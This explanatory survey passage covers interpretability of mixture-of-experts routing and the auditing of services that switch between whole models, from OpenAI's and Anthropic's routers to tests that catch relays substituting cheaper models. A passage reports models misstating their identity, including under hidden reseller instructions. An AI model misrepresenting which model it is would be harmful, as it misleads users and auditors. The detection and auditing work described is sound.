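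To score the descriptions, a second language model received 100 passages per expert. In 15, the highlighted tokens were ones the router had sent to the expert. In the other 85, the router had never selected the expert, and the highlighted tokens were random. The table gives the average F1.

| Explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
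| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, 19 per cent of the labels from Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero.

RouterInterp's lead may come partly from its longer descriptions, which can run to several sentences, whereas Herbst and colleagues asked for at most 12 words. However, going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description and only 0.03 to its score. A version that gave the language model whole passages without sorting them by feature is a better comparison for judging the features' value. It scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the sorting added about 0.07.

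Lasy and colleagues also checked the scorer against human raters on 150 passages. It agreed with the raters 86 per cent of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time.

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap between 0.8 in one paper and 0.49 in the other comes from the mix of positive and negative cases. A scorer that always answers "active" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of positive cases, $p$. Its F1 is therefore

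$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Labelling every case positive would give an F1 of 0.67 on Herbst and colleagues' test, where half the cases are positive, and 0.26 on Lasy and colleagues' test, where 15 per cent are. So an F1 of 0.8 on the first test is less impressive than it looks, and 0.49 on the second is more impressive, because the first score is 0.13 above its baseline and the second is 0.23 above.

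RouterInterp's results show how large the effect is. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, the scorer would correctly identify 9.6 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly accept 10.8 of the 85 negative ones, or about 13 per cent. With the same error rates, it would identify 6.4 of 10 positive passages and wrongly accept 1.3 of 10 negative ones. The F1 calculated from these figures rises from 0.54 to 0.72, although the explanations are no better.

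The tests also differ in difficulty. Herbst and colleagues used the snippets to which each expert contributed most, where its role should be clearest, and their scorer could accept a rough match. Lasy and colleagues included ordinary cases in which the router selected an expert, and they warned their scorer against false positives and told it that a shared word or topic was not enough. Herbst and colleagues' labels also describe when an expert has a large effect, while Lasy and colleagues tested whether the router selected it at all, so some of the lower score comes from this difference in what was tested.

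### Which test suits an auditor

An auditor with a routing log needs a test like the one Lasy and colleagues used, because the log records every selection and most of them are unremarkable. The two parts of F1, recall and precision, also matter separately. A recall of 0.64 means that an expert's description fits about two thirds of the passages for which the log lists that expert. A precision of 0.47 means that the router used the expert for fewer than half of the passages that fit its description. That precision applies only when the router selects the expert for about 15 per cent of passages, and it would be lower for an expert selected less often.

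If an auditor instead wants to know which expert pushed the model towards the word "refuse", it makes sense to rank examples by the expert's contribution, as Herbst and colleagues did. But the test should also include examples where the expert contributed less, and a realistic number of negative cases.

In either case, a label should fit its own expert better than it fits the others. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) scores labels this way for other parts of a network. A language model describes a part from passages that strongly activate that part, then tests the description on new passages. The score is lowered if the description also fits other parts. A correction like this would lower the scores of ERNIE's two "mid-word" labels.

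### Clean neurons, mixed inputs

The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Herbst and colleagues probe the neurons inside an expert, while Lasy and colleagues examine the tokens the router sends to it. Suppose an expert has two neurons, one that responds only to injuries and one that responds only to electronic components. A probe for injuries would need only the first neuron, but no single topic describes the expert, because the router sends it two unrelated kinds of token.

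Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use toy models to show how routing can reduce the number of features that share a neuron. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. In one comparison, a dense network had six numbers to store 20 features in, and a mixture had three experts with two numbers each. The two stored similar numbers of features, 10 in the dense network and 8 in the mixture. Any two features could interfere with each other in the dense network, but only features in the same expert could do so in the mixture. Superposition fell further as the number of experts rose, but the dense network always reconstructed the features more accurately.

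Even in these toy models, 461 of 1,000 experts, each from a mixture of ten, had no feature that was free of interference. Another 387 had one such feature, and 152 had more than one. When an expert had exactly one, the router sent it 67 per cent of the inputs that contained only that feature, but just 18 per cent of all the inputs that contained it, with the rest going to other experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson caution that real language models have far more complicated features and routing.

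The toy results raise a problem for Lasy and colleagues' argument about interference. If unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together, they could share neurons for the same reason, and those neurons would respond to more than one topic. The 58 concepts that Herbst and colleagues probed for are mostly general categories such as nouns and function calls, so their probes might not reveal that a neuron responds to both bruises and diodes.

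Herbst and colleagues' own data contain some evidence of mixed inputs. They compared the tokens each expert received, and the tokens it made more likely, with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The LaTeX expert, whose label had a perfect F1, scored 0.35 for the tokens it made more likely, a fairly narrow set, but only 0.07 for the tokens it received, which were close to the layer's usual mix. The measure ignores context, though, so it would not show that an expert received commas only from mathematical texts.

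Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide broader evidence from six language models. They ranked neurons by the size of their contributions on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25 per cent in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for different domains. Some of this overlap arises because similar texts use the same experts, but it was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the neurons had been chosen at random within those experts.

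Each domain's neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also held neurons for other domains. For any given domain, between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held most of the neurons that were important only for that domain, and the router used those experts more for that domain's text. This would explain why researchers find both that experts favour certain subjects and that no subject describes an expert well. The format of the text also mattered, since multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons on average.

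A layer's output may be hard to read even when its neurons are clean. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to compare a small mixture with a small dense model. They found 910 features unique to the mixture and 3,226 unique to the dense model, which they interpret as a sign that the mixture is more specialised. But the mixture's unique features were active more often than the shared ones, which could equally mean that those features are broader, and the researchers did not examine what the features represented.

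Mankash and colleagues examined the individual numbers that a layer adds to the running total. In their small models, these numbers were harder to read in a standard mixture, where they scored 0.27, than in a dense model, where they scored 0.38. All the selected experts add to the same numbers, so their contributions mix even if each expert's neurons are clean.

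## Mixtures designed to be read

Developers usually train a mixture for accuracy and leave others to interpret it afterwards. They could instead restrict the experts, the router or both before training, so that knowing which experts handled a case helps to explain the output. How much accuracy they lose depends on which part they restrict.

### One readable expert per case

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) uses linear models or small decision trees as experts. Each expert outputs a complete prediction, unlike the experts in a language model's layers. An assigner serves as the router and picks one expert for each case.

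Suppose a bank has two linear experts, with income and debt in thousands:

$$f_1 = 0.50 + 0.008\cdot\text{income} - 0.010\cdot\text{debt}, \qquad f_2 = 0.30 + 0.012\cdot\text{income} - 0.004\cdot\text{debt}$$

An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, and the assigner picks expert 1. The score is 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.70, so a bank that requires at least 0.75 refuses the loan. This sum explains the score exactly, because it is how expert 1 computed it. But expert 2 would have given the same applicant 0.82, enough for a loan. The refusal therefore depended on the assigner's choice, which expert 1's coefficients don't explain. If the assigner is a neural network, the bank may be unable to explain that choice.

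Now suppose the assigner follows a readable rule, which is to pick expert 1 if the debt is at least 40 per cent of income, and the applicant's debt is exactly 40 per cent. Paying off 100 moves the applicant to expert 2 and raises the score from 0.70 to 0.82. Going by expert 1's coefficients alone, the applicant would have to pay off 5,000 to reach 0.75. To be correct, the advice in a refusal letter has to be based on the assigner's rule as well as the coefficients.

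The bank could remove the jump by averaging the experts, with weights $g_j$ that change gradually with the input. But the effect of a small change in feature $x_i$ then has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j g_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j f_j \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first sum comes from the experts' coefficients and the second from the change in their weights, so nobody can work out the effect from the experts alone. *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a combination of several experts can be hard to understand, and that the assigner must be interpretable too. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines experts of different kinds. Where the data are varied, several of them contribute to a prediction, so one expert's formula no longer explains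 it.

### What a readable assigner costs

Ismail and colleagues tested several combinations, each with 20 experts, on sales data with 30 features from the Rossmann store chain. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better).

| Model | Assigner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | none | 1,499 |
| One small tree | none | 1,181 |
| 20 linear experts | linear | 1,299 |
| 20 small trees | linear | 821 |
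| 20 linear experts | neural network | 671 |
| 20 small trees | neural network | 548 |
| One neural network | none | 458 |

With linear experts, replacing the linear assigner with a neural network cut the error almost in half. Much of the prediction therefore depended on the neural assigner, which nobody can read. Readability reduced accuracy much less on other data. On FICO credit scores, the fully readable version had an error of 3.37, against 3.32 for a neural network. In forecasts of electricity use and climate, a linear assigner did about as well as a neural one.

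Another version adds a neural network as an extra expert for difficult cases. On the Rossmann data, it sent 43 per cent of cases to small trees and had an error of 452, slightly lower than the network's alone. A bank could use this to give some applicants exact explanations without losing accuracy, but the others would get only approximate ones. A neural network would also decide which applicants got which kind of explanation.

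For electricity use, Ismail and colleagues print a complete model with two linear experts and a linear assigner. The assigner computes a score for each expert from three earlier readings and both experts' recent errors, and the higher score wins. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$-0.02\,x_{t-1} - 0.08\,x_{t-2} + 0.82\,x_{t-3} + 0.15\,e_1 - 0.11\,e_2$$

and the assigner picks expert 1 if this is positive. A larger recent error $e_1$ by expert 1 thus makes the assigner more likely to pick expert 1 again, and the same is true of expert 2. This is the opposite of what one might expect. It does little harm here, since the experts output 0.83 and 0.82 when all three readings are 1, but a reviewer could spot it only because the assigner is readable.

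Ismail and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict whether a change in the input would raise, lower or not affect a sales forecast. They were right 69 per cent of the time with the chosen expert's explanation and 42 per cent with SHAP's explanation of a neural network. But the explanations were of different models, and the readable model used a linear assigner, so its simplicity may account for part of the difference. A bank that chose the readable model for its explanations would also have to accept larger errors.

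### MoE-X: fewer active neurons

A language model can't use a handful of linear formulas as its experts, so its designers try to make smaller parts readable. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues argue in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) that a layer needs less superposition if it has many neurons but few are active at once. Their model, MoE-X, uses neurons that output exactly zero when their input is negative. In one test, this reduced the average number of active neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166. MoE-X also has a different router, which estimates how many of each expert's neurons would be active and selects the experts with the fewest.

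Yang and colleagues trained small models on records of chess games because the board position provides known facts to look for. For each fact, such as whether a certain piece is on a certain square, they found the neuron that best indicated it. Coverage is the average F1 score of these neurons. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons' activity.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
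|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with only the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Mixture with only the new neurons | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture already had nearly all of MoE-X's advantage over the dense model in coverage. Some of that advantage may be due to chance, because the mixtures had 16,384 neurons to search and the dense model had 4,096. MoE-X's gain in reconstruction over the ordinary mixture is more convincing, since both had the same number of neurons, but it comes almost entirely from the new neurons. The new router added only about 0.01 to each score. It also makes a routing log less useful in one respect, because it selects experts that are likely to have few active neurons, whatever the text is about.

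MoE-X lost little accuracy compared with an ordinary mixture. Yang and colleagues trained language models that use 180 million and 555 million parameters per token. The smaller MoE-X had 2 to 9 per cent higher perplexity than the ordinary mixture on three of four test sets. The larger one did better on two sets and worse on the other two.

### Monet: 262,144 experts in each layer

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) try to give each expert a single concept by using a very large number of experts. Storing 262,144 separate experts in every layer would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two parts, one from each of two sets of 512. This gives 512 × 512 possible experts, so quadrupling the number of experts only requires doubling the number of parts.

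For each expert, Park and colleagues list the tokens for which the router gives it the most weight. One expert's list consists of American state names. Another, labelled "Bay Areas", is less clear, because seven of its ten examples are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". They acknowledge that they only give examples of their method of describing experts and have not measured how well it works.

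Removing experts is a better test, because it checks whether they affect the output. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. They then removed each subject's experts and repeated the MMLU test. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy in chemistry by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the biology experts lowered accuracy in biology by 4.7. The average fall in the target subject was 2.7 points, and other subjects usually changed by less than one. These falls are larger than they look, because models of this size answered only about 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and guessing would get 25 per cent. When Park and colleagues removed neurons from dense models, accuracy fell in many unrelated subjects, but they removed 6 per cent of the neurons on average, compared with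 2.2 per cent of Monet's experts.

The results for programming languages are stronger. When the Python experts were removed from a model trained on code, the share of Python tasks it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points. The average fall for five other languages was 1.1 points. Removing experts associated with toxic text was less effective. Removing 4.1 per cent of experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 0.93 to 0.77, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4 per cent lowered it to 0.56 but also slightly reduced benchmark scores.

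These tests show that groups of experts matter for particular subjects, but not that each expert has one meaning. On the chess test, Yang and colleagues found that both versions of Monet scored below the dense model, with coverage of 0.31 and 0.28. They suspect that Monet's experts can't work independently because they share parts.

Monet's largest model has 4.1 billion parameters. Its better version averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks, against 0.520 for a dense model of similar size with the same training. The loss of speed probably matters more. To run efficiently on real hardware, Monet computes all the parts for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero, so it loses much of the saving in computation that makes mixtures attractive.

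### Geometric routing: experts with one neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, shrink each expert to a single neuron. Their model has eight layers of 1,024 such "rank-one" experts. For a hidden state $h$, an expert with routing weight $w$ contributes

$$w\, s(a \cdot h)\, b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed lists of numbers and $s$ is a simple curve. Whatever the input, the expert can only add a multiple of $b$ to the network's running total. To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak look up which words $b$ makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "earlier", and another promotes the names of European capitals.

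The router places each token and each expert in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the experts as monosemantic by construction. But when they inspected the top ten words for each of the 8,192 experts, only about 15 per cent of the experts clearly had one meaning, and about 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic. An expert that writes in one direction can still promote several unrelated words.

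They also tested whether the clear labels predict what happens when someone changes an expert:

- Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34 per cent. Blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.
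- Replacing the place-name expert's $b$ lowered the probability of place names by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.
- Moving tokens towards the time expert in the router's space raised the probability of time words on 98 per cent of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 per cent. Across ten categories, the increases ranged from 3 to 453 per cent.

This is better evidence than the labels alone, because a label could match the words most associated with an expert even if the expert had no effect. But the comparison for blocking is weak. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but the router would seldom have selected that expert out of 1,024. Blocking another expert that the router had selected would be a fairer comparison.

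The effects also don't always add up. In one test, steering towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent. Also steering towards a place-name expert in the same layer cut the increase to 41 per cent, while adding a number expert in a different layer instead left it at 513 per cent. Testing one expert can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of changing two.

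Experts under an ordinary linear router could also be steered, by up to 293 per cent. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that the geometric router is better because people can find the right expert from its position, without running test prompts. But the word labels come from $b$, which a rank-one expert has under any router, so most of the readability seems to come from the experts, not the router.

The model has only about 80 million parameters, and its companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, reports that it predicts text less well than two alternatives. Perplexity was 33.93 with geometric routing and 32.76 with a linear router that had over five times as many routing parameters. A dense network with the same total number of parameters reached 29.36, though it did 93 times as much computation in the layers that the experts replace. The companion paper acknowledges that rank-one experts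 use their parameters less efficiently at this scale.

### When two experts share a meaning

Small experts can also store concepts in combinations. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post by a developer of Monet-like models, gives an example with two experts. Activity in the first alone means "dog", activity in the second alone means "cat", and equal activity in both means "bird". Someone who studied each expert separately might label them "dog" and "cat", but blocking the "dog" expert in a text about birds would turn "bird" into "cat". The developer allows up to 12 experts per layer for each token and agrees that this leaves room for such combinations.

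The developer proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than they would be if independent. This could find candidate pairs, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because experts for "Paris" and "France" would also be active together. A stronger test would block each expert separately and then both, and compare the results with those expected from their labels.

### Recording why an expert was chosen

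None of these language models fully reveals why the router selected an expert. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, address part of this problem. Their design adds a running record of 128 numbers, which every layer updates and only the routers read. Suppose the record favours expert 5 over expert 9 by 0.6 in the tenth layer. Because the record is a sum of updates, an auditor can divide the 0.6 exactly among the earlier layers, for example 0.3 from layer 2, 0.4 from layer 6 and −0.1 from layer 8.

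The routers do use the record. Removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 88 per cent of decisions in one family of 1.4-billion-parameter models and 70 per cent in another. The design added less than 1 per cent to the computation and hardly changed perplexity.

The division is exact only for the record's part of the score, because the router also reads the ordinary hidden state. It also only imperfectly predicts the effect of removing an update: the correlation between an update's recorded share and that effect was 0.37 in one family and 0.82 in the other. A gradient-based method did better, at 0.77 and 0.89. The 128 numbers are also unlabelled, so an auditor could learn that layer 6 favoured expert 5, but not that this was because the applicant was self-employed.

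### Scale and efficiency

Making experts readable may require more of them than a developer would otherwise want. In image models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that experts became steadily less polysemantic as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. But in *Multi-Head Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), one ordinary design stopped improving on a language benchmark after 64 experts, while a modified design kept improving up to 256, the largest number tested.

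The limit therefore depends on the design. Large models such as Kimi K3 now have hundreds of experts and select only a small share of them for each token. Herbst and colleagues argue that this trend, which developers follow for performance, is also making neurons cleaner. If so, large models may get some of the benefit as a by-product. Researchers can also analyse existing mixtures without redesigning them. For instance, *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an ordinary mixture, one or two experts dominated at least 85 per cent of the features in each layer studied.

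But the trend towards more experts supports only part of the case for these designs. Kimi K3 has far fewer experts per layer than Monet, and selecting a small share of experts doesn't limit each one to a single neuron or make the basis for the router's selections readable. The 2026 language-model designs, with 1.4 billion and about 80 million parameters, are also smaller than Monet. Ternovtsii and Bilak warn that the effects of their interventions may change in models with billions of parameters, and the developer of the Monet-like models wants to see results with at least 8 billion parameters before expecting the approach to scale.

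## Systems that switch between whole models

Even in a mixture of experts designed to be interpretable, an auditor has to work out what each selected expert contributed. A model router seems to avoid this problem because it sends each request to a complete model, which usually writes the whole answer. For one loan application, the router makes one decision instead of thousands, and the provider can log it as the name of the chosen model. But the applicant, and any bank that buys answers from the provider, sees only the text and can't tell which model wrote it unless the provider discloses the name.

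### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models behind a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, takes the harder ones. The router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and how often answers are correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" models take over.

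The choice of model affects how far a user can rely on the answer. On SimpleQA, without web access, the reasoning model answered 55 per cent of questions correctly and 40 per cent wrongly. Its mini version got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and left about half unanswered. The same question could therefore get a correct answer in the morning and no answer in the afternoon, only because the user had sent many messages in between. Resending the question later may not show which model answered the first time, because the router changes with training.

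Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that they missed older models and resented losing control, while developers complained of worse performance. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for pro users, fixed faults in the router and raised usage limits. It had introduced the router partly to replace a menu of models that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". Goldman's interviewees also gave economic and technical reasons for routing, saying that a provider can keep using older models for questions whose answers rarely change and can upgrade one model without retraining the rest.

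In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use of routing, for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the system decided this for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

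The Decoder reported that users got no notice of these switches. Users who examined the system found that it also sent questions about ChatGPT's own persona and harmless personal messages to a stricter model. Their tests don't establish how often this happened, but Turley's explanation confirms that users had to ask to learn of a switch, which they had no reason to do unless they suspected one. Critics called the system patronising and wanted OpenAI to be more open about when and why it switched models.

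Asking a model for its name is also an unreliable way to identify it unless the provider has given it the right name. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of fresh conversations. Hidden instructions of the kind a reseller might add made every substitute model in the study claim to be the advertised one.

Four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Plus and Pro subscribers kept it. The router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. The added use cost OpenAI money, and a person familiar with the decision told WIRED that long waits had reduced the number of daily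 users. OpenAI said the users who lost the router preferred the standard chat.

With this change, OpenAI also stopped automatically transferring free users in distress to models designed for such conversations. It justified this by pointing to the better safety scores of the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant. Free users can now tell more easily which model answered, but they have to recognise for themselves which questions need a slower one.

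### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model available only to vetted partners, but adds classifiers that check requests for risky topics. Fortune (2026) reported that requests about cybersecurity and biology went to a weaker model and that the user saw a notice. Users saw no notice for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

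Only requests about frontier model development were affected without notice, and at first they did not involve a switch between models. The original card, which Willison (2026) quoted at length, said that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic would instead weaken Fable itself, which it could do by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (lists of numbers that shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or applying a small set of extra weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Some press reports contradict this account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model, and Futurism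 reported something similar.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build dangerous systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also stop people willing to break those terms. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported fears that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would hinder academic research.

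The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8. It kept the restriction and added a national-security reason, to prevent adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

The original safeguard would have been harder to trace than a switch between models. A log would have correctly shown Fable 5 as the model used, even though a weakened version of it produced the answer. A researcher who got poor advice about training a model could not have told whether Anthropic had reduced Fable's ability to answer or the question was too hard for it.

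Visible switches still complicate test results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 per cent. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, but in 20.9 per cent of trials Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. An average of the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores, weighted by that share, would be 86.9 per cent. Fable 5's lower score could be due to chance, to harder tasks among those that triggered a switch, or to the handover itself. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no switch in over 95 per cent of Fable sessions, so coding tests may trigger more switches than ordinary use.

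### What providers disclose now

In Anthropic's apps, the model a conversation switches to now depends on both the requested model and the topic. The table combines information from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Higher-risk biology | Frontier model development |
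|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no switch | no switch |

The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with that model until the user changes it back. Users can turn automatic switching off in a setting, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user whose own message was harmless may not understand why the notice appeared.

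When developers connect their own software to Claude, the default is to return a refusal rather than switching to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response usually states which policy area triggered the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer opts in to switching, the response identifies the model that answered, marks each switch between models, and lists every attempt.

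A program that looks only for the marks can miss a switch. Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, Anthropic may send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. The responses to those messages contain no mark because no model refused them, but they still name the model and list it as a fallback. A bank that wants a complete record should save the model's name and the list of attempts with every answer.

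These records also matter to people who evaluate models. Inspect, the evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets testers choose the fallback models. If they choose none, it records the refusal instead, so they don't mistake Opus 4.8's output for Fable's.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for GPT-5.6. Some requests about cybersecurity or biology go through extra safety checks, and a message warns the user of a delay. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently "through this control". That wording doesn't cover other kinds of routing, and OpenAI wrote it before releasing its GPT-6 models.

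### Testing which model answered

Many customers reach models through a relay, a reseller that passes their requests to various providers. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by repeatedly asking the relay to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and, according to *SLICE* (2026), each model has its own reproducible bias.

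Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 70 per cent of its answers. An honest relay should return about 35 sevens in 50 answers, and would rarely return fewer than 28. A relay that returns only 10 is almost certainly doing something different. Miao and colleagues use five such questions, with 250 requests in total, and combine the five comparisons into one probability. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. An audit cost less than five US cents on the four models they priced.

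A difference in the answers doesn't prove that the relay used another model. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes in settings could trigger an alarm for some models. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own default instructions, software and degree of randomness, usually without documenting them.

A relay that substitutes only some requests is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

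$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, $q$ is the probability that one of its answers is recognisable as the substitute's, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. If the relay substitutes 10 per cent of requests, half the substitute's answers are recognisable and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk, 60 requests are enough. If the relay substitutes only 1 per cent, the auditor needs 600. These figures assume that the genuine model never gives a suspicious answer. If it sometimes does, the number of requests needed can grow with the square of $1/\epsilon$, so reducing the share to a tenth could require a hundred times as many.

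*KBF* (2026) tests for model substitution with questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. For four pairs of comparable models, it reached 95 per cent detection only once the relay was substituting between 22 and 55 per cent of requests, even with two rounds of questions.

Later messages in a long conversation cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, a relay that switched to a cheaper model after the fourth turn would have saved 52 to 61 per cent of the bill. Such a late switch is also hard to detect because the new model imitates the style of the earlier replies. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and set it to flag about 5 per cent of genuine replies. The table gives the share of substitute replies it flagged when the claimed model was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

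| Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over from Sonnet | After retraining the classifier on such takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Retraining did not help with MiniMax, which the classifier had never seen.

Asking for a random choice still reveals the substitute, but it can also flag an honest relay by mistake. Gemma-3-27B's "random" digit was 3 in 94 per cent of answers in fresh conversations, but 7 in 77 per cent of answers in long ones. A test that compared long sessions with fresh conversations flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28 per cent of them.

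Tian's own test, LINEUP, avoids both errors by comparing replies to the same conversation:

1. At one turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times and collects the replies.
2. A classifier scores how closely each of these replies, and the relay's, resembles the claimed model's writing.
3. The relay's rank among the five replies becomes a number $u$. The least similar reply gets a random value between 0 and 0.2, the next between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on.
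4. The auditor repeats this for four turns and flags the relay if $-2\sum \ln u$ exceeds 15.5.

An honest relay's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, however poor the classifier is, so the threshold should flag only 5 per cent of honest sessions. One turn is weak evidence, because an honest reply comes last a fifth of the time. If $u$ is 0.1 in all four turns, the sum is 18.4 and the auditor flags the relay. If $u$ is 0.1 in three turns and 0.5 in the fourth, the sum is 15.2, just below the threshold, and the auditor does not flag it.

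In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, LINEUP flagged 81 per cent of sessions with a substitute model and 5.6 per cent of honest sessions. The 16 extra requests cost about 45 US cents for Sonnet. The auditor needs access to the official model at around the same time and must use the same settings and reasoning effort as the relay.

Comparisons with an official service can expose switching by a relay, but they are much less useful for detecting switching by the provider itself. They can work for an app like ChatGPT only if the provider also offers direct access to each model under matching settings. They would probably have missed Fable's first safeguard. It depended on the topic, so questions about letters and colours would not have triggered it. Even if it had affected a random 0.03 per cent of requests instead, detecting it would have taken about 20,000 requests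 by the formula above, assuming that half the weakened answers were recognisable.

### Signed statements of identity

Tian notes that a relay can forge the fields that accompany an answer, including any that identify the model. A digital signature would make this much harder. The developer would sign a statement containing the model's name, its version, and short codes computed from the exact request and answer. Anyone could check the signature with the developer's public key, but only the developer could produce it. If a relay used another model, it would have no valid signature for that answer. If it secretly added instructions to the request, the request's code would not match what the customer had sent.

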